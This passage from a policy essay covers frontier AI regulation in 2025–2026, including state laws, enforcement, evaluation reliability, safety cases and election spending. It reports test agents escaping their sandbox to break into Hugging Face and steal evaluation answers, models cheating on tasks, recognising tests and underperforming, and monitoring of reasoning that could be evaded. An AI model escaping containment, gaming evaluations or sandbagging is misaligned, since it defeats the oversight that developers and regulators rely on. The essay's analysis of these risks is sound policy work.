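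The European code calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Since few people are qualified, companies may use the second exception often. Still, the code is stricter than CCIA, an industry association, suggested when it opposed mandatory outside audits in New York, arguing in part that the code lets companies choose internal assessments instead.

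### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 began as a smaller bill, meant mainly to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he would add a requirement for the largest companies to make public disclosures (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). He was following the advice of Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group, which called the approach "trust, but verify".

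The law now requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models and how it governs its own use of them. The National Law Review notes that the developer must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

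California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and violations include a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". That clause turned a voluntary policy into a legal duty. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The bill lost much of its "verify" part before it passed. In mid-2025 it still required annual outside audits. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis from that September, the sponsors narrowed the bill to address opposition. They dropped the audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology-industry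 lobbying.

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill in June 2025, which would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version she signed in March 2026 follows California's closely and takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write more detailed rules, a power mostly missing from California's law.

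| Stage | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies, 2023 | The company | The company, sometimes with invited testers | The policy | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The company | Nobody with legal power | A framework | None |
| EU act and code, 2025 | The company, subject to the AI Office | The AI Office, often with outside evaluators | Summaries, where needed | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
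| California, 2025 | The company | The attorney general | A framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York, as amended in 2026 | The company, subject to state rules | A new state office | A framework and a report on each new model | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The American penalties are small for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares them with those in an earlier, stricter bill, which capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train a model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that computation cost $200 million, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million.

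### Keeping a promise and meeting a standard

Suppose Company A promises to have outside experts test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. Company B promises only to consider doing so. Each then releases a model that no outsider has tested. California can seek up to $1 million from Company A. If Company B did consider outside testing, the state probably can't seek anything from it, even if its model is more dangerous.

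Under a duty to reach a fixed level of safety, both companies would have to show that their models were safe enough, whatever they had promised. New York's original bill imposed such a duty, and a prosecutor could have used it against a company with weak safeguards even if the company had described them accurately. Hochul's objection was still reasonable, because neither developers nor the state could tell from the bill how much risk was too much.

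Other industries have put numbers on acceptable risk. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested similar thresholds for AI. A company could place a model in ASL-4, one of Anthropic's higher levels, if its risk before safeguards exceeded 1 in 10,000 a year. The threshold for ASL-3 would be 1 in a million. Engineers can estimate the risk for aircraft from decades of records on how parts fail. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so a developer could choose assumptions that put its model below a threshold.

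The best argument for starting with companies' own frameworks is that a law based on them can give legislators evidence for writing better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait, so it helps to begin with a law that produces evidence about risks. The argument depends on that evidence reaching legislators.

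A third way to set the standard is for an industry to write a common code that a government agency supervises. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites American stockbrokers, whose self-regulatory body answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and electricity companies, whose rules for preventing blackouts are overseen by a federal regulator. A common code would stop a developer from gaining an advantage by promising less than its rivals. But the companies could still agree on a low standard, and they would have to avoid colluding on prices or products when they met.

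### Enforcement in 2026

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said this rating triggered protections against deception and sabotage by the model itself. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". A court deciding such a dispute would have to interpret a document that the defendant wrote and could have written more vaguely.

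A much larger test followed that summer. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models' agents found a previously unknown flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the evaluation's answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

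The incident probably didn't have to be reported under any state law. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, at least a bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the incident arguably happened outside such a test. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone, and even harder to connect the break-in to mass death or a billion dollars of damage.

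California's emergency office reached the same conclusion. Its deputy director for homeland security told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The public learned the details because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose them. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate what happened, but only between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

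Arnold and Llerena criticize the laws for requiring a report only if a model was deceptive or an incident showed a greater danger, because officials often need a report to find out whether either is true. They would also require reports of unexpected capabilities and security failures before anyone is harmed, including in models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 covers internal use to some extent. Large developers send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* states, on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses.

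That August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Reuters had reported in February that the office of the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had begun building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Without waiting for new legislation, Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company in November.

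The opening page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own policies, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. If Bonta wins, the court could order OpenAI to adopt particular safeguards, which would set a standard from outside the company, something the legislature had declined to do.

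Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same month. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on general law, since private groups cannot enforce SB 53. One of the legal teams is from the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. This resembles the organised litigation that Charles Epp argued rights claimants needed, and AI safety had very little of it a few years ago.

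### Promising less

Companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like, as long as they publish the changes. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which replaced this structure in February 2026, separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do alone, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. It also adds a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts will review. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) called the policy "the voluntary framework we use" and said it was keeping what had worked and correcting what hadn't.

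The new version came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the law probably didn't cause it. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 to satisfy California, so it could weaken the voluntary policy without affecting its legal duties. Other developers can also manage their legal exposure by keeping ambitious plans in one document and enforceable promises in another.

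In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the added transparency but notes that most of it still depends on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI would rather a company admit its limits than leave a promise in place that it won't honour. It also worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. There was some sign of this by July, when KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades nine AI companies on safety, had warned that many of them were quietly retreating from their commitments.

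Illinois has tried to make the promises easier to check. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires yearly audits by independent third parties. New York had removed a similar requirement after negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Auditors in Illinois will be able to find that a company skipped a promised test. But they will compare a company's conduct with its own framework, so a company whose framework promises little can pass easily, and audits may even encourage companies to promise less.

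Reporting duties create a similar incentive. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that has to disclose the results of its risk assessments does better by testing less if the law sets no minimum for those assessments. They propose setting minimum requirements and letting companies report some findings anonymously, so that the most careful developer doesn't look like the most dangerous.

### Companies as co-authors

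Developers have helped with the idea at nearly every stage. Their staff co-wrote the early papers, METR consulted several parties on its proposal, and developers attended special meetings on the European code. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has since endorsed the nearly identical laws in California, New York and Illinois as a route to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

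The experts also change jobs, and *Trust but Verify* lists where its contributors have gone since they did the work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball is at OpenAI. Michael Chen went to the California office that receives incident reports, and two others joined Coefficient Giving. Few people understand frontier safety policy, so this is hard to avoid, but it means that a small group has designed the rules, advised on carrying them out, and taken jobs both in government and at the companies the rules cover.

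Some of this involvement is useful. In 2023 only the companies knew how long a serious evaluation took or how a model might be stolen, and a law written without them might have required the impossible. But their involvement probably biases the rules towards whatever they already do. California kept the requirement to publish a framework, which the leading developers already had. It dropped outside audits, along with the duty in the vetoed SB 1047 to be able to shut a model down. The California State Assembly analysis of mid-2025 describes the equivalent part of SB 53 as "a disclosure requirement only". Still, the companies don't always resist stricter rules. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI joined the industry's fight against the Illinois audits.

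### How reliable the evaluations are

All of these rules rely on evaluations to show whether a model is dangerous. A test that finds a dangerous skill is fairly strong evidence, because the model has demonstrated the skill. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. The model may also have recognised the test and deliberately performed worse.

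Even a perfect test can't easily rule out rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each attempt, and testers make n independent attempts. The chance that they see no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model completes n test attempts without failing, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 300 clean attempts, they can be that confident only that the model fails less than 1 percent of the time. To show that it fails less than once in a million attempts, they would need about three million clean ones. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

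Models increasingly violate that assumption. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several leading models a mixture of test conversations and real ones and asked which were which. In a random pair with one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Humans did better, at 92 percent, but the models were well above chance. A model that can recognize a test may still behave the same way in it, but testers can no longer assume that it will. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, concluded in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder for this reason.

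A 2026 METR report, which Arnold and Llerena quote, found that models also "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". One model that had to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. Because cheating can make a model look more capable than it is and holding back makes it look safer, testers can't correct for both by adjusting scores in one direction.

Tests of language models also have ordinary measurement problems. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 of them and found that only about 16 percent used statistical methods to compare results. Most of these tests measured general abilities such as reasoning, so the study provides little direct evidence about tests for weapons or hacking skills, although the same research community builds both kinds.

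Companies already have to make decisions based on inconclusive tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed its stricter ASL-3 protections, but it applied them because it could no longer rule out the danger. That was sensible, but the American laws don't require it, and a company with a looser framework could treat the same result as permission to proceed. Judges may also find a published evaluation more conclusive than the people who ran it do, much as graduates of Henry Manne's course picked up economic terms without the statistics.

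### Alignment ideas that no rule requires

The laws draw mostly on the first half of the 2023 proposal, testing for capabilities. The second half, testing for propensity, is closer to alignment research. Propensity appears in the laws mainly through broad language about loss of control, and no law specifies how to measure it.

Interpretability is the clearest omission. A rule could in theory require developers to show from a model's internal workings that the model wasn't planning to deceive anyone, but no current method can show this reliably. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei set a goal of detecting most problems in models this way by 2027, which implies that nobody could do it yet. Researchers also disagree about whether the approach will work at all. Legislators would have no pass mark to write into a bill, and a requirement might favour the company with the largest interpretability team.

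Some safety ideas would be easier to turn into rules. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. In July 2025, researchers from several competing companies warned that this kind of monitoring was fragile because some kinds of training could teach models to hide or abandon readable reasoning. A law could ban such training, but it would dictate how engineers build models, which legislators have avoided, and it might be outdated within a year. The European code mentions transparent reasoning as an example of an emerging safeguard and lets companies decide whether to use it.

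An idea can still become binding if a company puts it in its safety framework. If a developer promised to inspect a model's internal workings before each release, California could penalise the developer for skipping an inspection. This gives alignment researchers inside companies some influence over the law, but also gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep new methods out of the framework.

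### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, for example that releasing a model won't significantly increase the risk of a major cyber-attack. The company then divides the claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests, records or expert judgment. This structure makes weak parts of the argument much easier to spot than a list of test results would.

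Britain adopted the method for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Since the 1990s, an operator has needed the regulator to accept its safety case before running an installation. The operator, rather than the inspector, has the burden of proof. An AI law could work the same way. Developers could choose their own safeguards, but an outsider would decide whether the result was good enough.

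In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments an AI developer might make that a model is safe. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that other trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe. Capability evaluations support the first argument, which gets weaker as models improve. Once that argument no longer holds, a company has to rely on its controls or on the model's good behaviour. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of control, and evidence of good behaviour comes from tests that models are learning to recognise.

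A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they set out to document that. An AI company that wants to release a finished model would be under more pressure to make the same mistake.

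The reviewer therefore needs the skill to find the flaw and the authority to delay the release. Google DeepMind's framework already provides for safety case reviews before some releases, but the company's own staff conduct them. The UK AI Security Institute has helped develop templates for AI safety cases and employs people who could judge one, but it can't reject a model. Neither can California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the legally required reports.

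## Allies, opponents and events that create political demand

Britain required safety cases for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded. Until then, oil platforms had worked under older rules, even though operators of hazardous plants on land had been submitting similar reports since the 1980s.

A good proposal can wait for years because a new rule provokes opposition immediately, while its benefits come later and often go unnoticed. Politicians take up a proposal when a company with money at stake asks for it, when they need a campaign issue, or when an event frightens voters. But the companies and politicians who support it usually want something slightly different from what the specialists proposed.

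### Business, inflation and the Chicago School

Large companies stood to gain from weaker antitrust enforcement, and in the 1970s they became better organised. In August 1971 Lewis Powell, then a corporate lawyer, sent the US Chamber of Commerce a confidential memo urging business to defend itself in universities, politics and the courts. Two months later Richard Nixon nominated him to the Supreme Court, where he wrote the *Sylvania* opinion in 1977. Historians disagree about how much influence the memo had, but many companies began to spend more on lobbying and on sympathetic scholarship, including Henry Manne's courses.

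From 1973 the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together, known as stagflation, which gave politicians another reason to listen to economists. Prices rose 11 percent in 1974, and unemployment reached 9 percent the following year. The usual remedies for one made the other worse, so politicians looked for ways to lower prices without slowing the economy. Economists had argued for years that federal regulators kept air fares and trucking rates high by keeping out competitors. Senator Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, became one of their most important allies and held hearings on the airlines in 1975. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and much of the trucking industry in 1980, although most large airlines and the truckers' union opposed it.

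Stagflation explains the change in antitrust less well. Congress at first responded to inflation with tougher enforcement. In 1974 it made price-fixing a felony, and in 1976 it required companies to notify the government before large mergers. Robert Bork credited new justices with most of his success, and all four of Nixon's appointees had joined the Court by January 1972, before the oil shock of 1973. Inflation probably still helped by making consumer prices the test of economic policy, which suited a theory whose supporters promised lower prices, and by helping to elect Ronald Reagan.

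### Warren, the "Better Deal" and Republican critics

Barry Lynn pitched his ideas to several of the Democrats running for president in 2016, with little effect, and even Bernie Sanders was lukewarm, according to Washington Monthly. Elizabeth Warren was more receptive because she had made her name attacking banks that were "too big to fail", and opposing monopoly extended that argument. Lynn and Lina Khan brought a stack of their magazine articles to her dinner that March. A few weeks later her staff asked Lynn to help organise the June event where she gave her speech. "I love markets!" she told the audience. Lynn thought this gave her a position of her own, between the party's business wing and Sanders's socialists.

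Friendships also helped. At Yale, Khan had discussed monopoly at length with another student, Michael Shapiro, who then joined Hillary Clinton's policy team. In 2016 Shapiro married Jessica Schumer, who had drafted the Democratic Party's platform and whose father, Chuck Schumer, became its leader in the Senate. After the election, Chuck Schumer's office consulted all 47 other Democratic senators and the main liberal think tanks about a programme for the party. He and Nancy Pelosi announced it in July 2017 as the "Better Deal", and it included a section on monopolies.

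By then the Democrats also had an April 2017 Hart Research poll, which found that 86 percent of voters thought a small number of very large corporations increasingly dominated the economy. Nearly 60 percent were "extremely concerned" about monopolies' control of the economy and politics. But the poll didn't show that anyone would change their vote. Two candidates who had run partly on the issue, Tom Perriello in Virginia and Zephyr Teachout in New York, had lost. The Better Deal did not mention the technology giants.

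Public anger at those companies grew over the following months. Investigators revealed how Russian operatives had used Facebook and Twitter during the 2016 election, and in March 2018 newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Neither scandal was mainly about monopoly, but Khan's article, already in print for months, contained a legal theory that politicians could use against companies they now wanted to confront.

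Many Republicans targeted the same companies because they believed the platforms suppressed conservative opinion. Two days after the *New York Times* reported Lynn's dismissal from New America, Tucker Carlson interviewed one of Lynn's colleagues on Fox News. Donald Trump's Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and a Republican-led Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in December, both before Khan took office. About twenty Republican senators voted to confirm her. The two parties found it harder to agree on a statute. A bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products passed the Senate Judiciary Committee by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022. Some Democrats feared it would discourage platforms from removing harmful posts, and Schumer never brought it to a floor vote.

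### SB 1047

AI safety advocates tested their own political support in California with SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

Before training a model above the bill's compute and cost thresholds, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyber-attack on infrastructure. The developer couldn't release the model if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and it protected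 whistleblowers.

Wiener made large concessions in August. He dropped a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it. He also removed the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices before they caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. A court would judge a developer much as it judges a barge owner accused of carelessness, by asking what precautions a sensible person in the same position would have taken. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and afterwards it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

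Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, and several Democrats in Congress, including Pelosi.

The opponents' best argument concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't foresee every modification or recall the copies, so fear of liability might have stopped Meta from publishing models that universities and small companies rely on. Wiener had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but the worry about lawsuits remained. The claim that the bill would burden start-ups directly was weaker, because very few could spend $100 million on one model. OpenAI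 argued that Congress should set the rules because the subject involved national security, but Congress was not close to passing any, which weakened the argument.

The Senate had passed the first version by 32 votes to 1, and the amended bill also cleared both houses easily. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. California's legislature has not overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years, so the large majorities did little to protect the bill. Newsom had heard from companies that employed thousands of Californians and from senior figures in his own party, while few of the bill's distinguished supporters could threaten him at an election.

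Newsom then appointed Li to help lead the expert group whose report Wiener used for SB 53. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 did not require courts to decide whether a developer had been careful enough, and it did not ban the release of unreasonably risky models. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after his veto.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 looks like the sort of event that opens what John Kingdon called a policy window. Public resignations by safety staff at leading companies followed in the autumn. But much of that year's tougher regulation came too early for these events to have caused it. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March. Illinois's governor signed the law requiring outside audits on 6 July, a week before the end of the period that METR and Redwood Research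 later examined, so legislators had voted for it before the affair was over.

The clearest changes after the attack were that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. The request does not clearly show that OpenAI changed its mind, since it could also serve the company's campaign for matching state laws.

It is too early to say how far legislators changed their proposals. At the August hearing they learned that OpenAI wasn't required to report the attack, which gave them a specific fault to correct, and specialists have proposed remedies. But California's legislature can pass almost no bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year, and its next session opens on 7 December. The bills introduced in the months after that will be better evidence than anything legislators said in the summer.

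### The 2026 elections

Both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

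Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). But this restriction has the same weakness as Manne's promise about corporate gifts, because Anthropic's money frees the non-profit's other funds for campaigns. The non-profit gave nearly $10 million in one reporting period to the super PAC that backed Public First's best-known candidate (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

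That candidate was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's allies ran ads warning that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (WYSU, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026), so the result was not a vote against regulation. In his victory speech, Lasher told both groups of companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

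The amounts below come mostly from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The vote shares are from the morning after the election.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
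| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for his opponent | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
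| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Trackers disagree on the totals because they count different groups. White's Tech Influence Watch put spending by AI super PACs at $79 million. Gage, using another tracker, reported $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that favour regulation. Those groups outspent the industry's side, although Axios had found them far behind in fundraising in July. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. Sledge reported that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the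 groups had realised how unpopular AI was. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews mocked her opponent's industry support with the nickname "Data Center Darline".

The general-election results are weak evidence of whether the money worked. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and in every general-election race in the table with a Democratic candidate, the Democrat won. Public First's network backed candidates from both parties, but its Democrats did well and its Republicans mostly lost. Leading the Future's Democrat in Florida also won, while its Republicans lost. All five targets of Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group backed by technology workers and teachers' unions, were defeated, but four were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. The fifth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the national swing can't explain his loss, but one race is not enough to show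 that Guardrails caused it.

The 2026 midterms changed who the field's allies in Congress are. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi, one of the bill's best-known opponents, was leaving. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but Trump can still veto their bills, so advocates will need Republican votes for any federal law before 2029. Most of the Republicans that Public First backed in close races will not be in Congress.

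### Concern about AI and votes about AI

Polls taken around the election seem to contradict each other. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models) a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

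Both can be right if the polls used different questions. A voter can call half a dozen issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that even when voters could pick several major factors, more cited government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than AI. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, voters ranked AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

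These findings mean that a legislator can safely vote to regulate AI, but can also ignore the subject with little political risk. Companies care intensely about it and have lobbyists. Broad public concern can help defeat an unpopular proposal, but it is less useful for getting a particular clause into a bill.

Data centres are an exception because people can see them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. An analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. The winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines on data centres (PBS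 News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)). But a voter who objects to a noisy building or a higher electricity bill may have no view on dangerous-capability evaluations. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's webinar that people felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

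### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Some safety advocates want to organise this discontent into a movement, but the political writer Anton Leicht thinks they would regret it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that AI safety lacks the kind of demand a movement can rally behind. The campaign to take Britain out of the European Union united people with very different motives around one fixed aim, whereas AI safety's aims have to change as the technology does. If a movement had formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, its demands would already be useless, and its members might regard any revision as betrayal.

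Advocates would also have no simple way to show that a revision worked, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of losing control of AI. Road safety campaigners could count deaths to justify moving from seat belts to speed limits. Without such a measure, Leicht expects that anger about jobs, inequality or big technology companies would drive revisions instead, and that legislators would pass whatever appeased it.

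Leicht also fears that organising would discredit support that already exists. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, partly because populist Republicans such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had opposed the moratorium. Leicht thinks their opposition persuaded senators because it looked genuine. If safety funders had paid to organise it, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as artificial. He would rather see small groups speak for particular constituencies. His model is Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047 and combined youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material.

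Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the opposite case. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men. In a 2025 survey, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will address AI whatever the safety community does, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what goes into the law. On this view, a bill is unlikely to cover extinction risk unless the people worried about it join those with more immediate complaints.

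Both sides fear extremism, for different reasons. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, police arrested a young man who had written about existential risk and posted in a forum run by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had warned the year before that a movement's worst members would damage the researchers associated with it. Transformer's article argues that political organising gives frightened people something better to do than turn to violence, and that decades of climate activism have led to little violence against oil executives.

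Leicht's prediction about capture has held up fairly well. The most successful AI campaigns of 2026 were about data centers, and the populists whom Gage describes object to who controls AI rather than to the technology itself. But Leicht underestimated how artificial the existing approach could look. Once an AI company had put $40 million into Public First, critics could link safety advocates to rich donors even without a mass movement. The Nation (2026) described the rival companies' election spending as a contest between "Big Tech billionaires", with no reason to prefer either side.

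McCoy is right about Congress but assumes that safety advocates know what to ask for once they have a say. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead. A large coalition would make it harder to put off settling that dispute.

### What each ally would change

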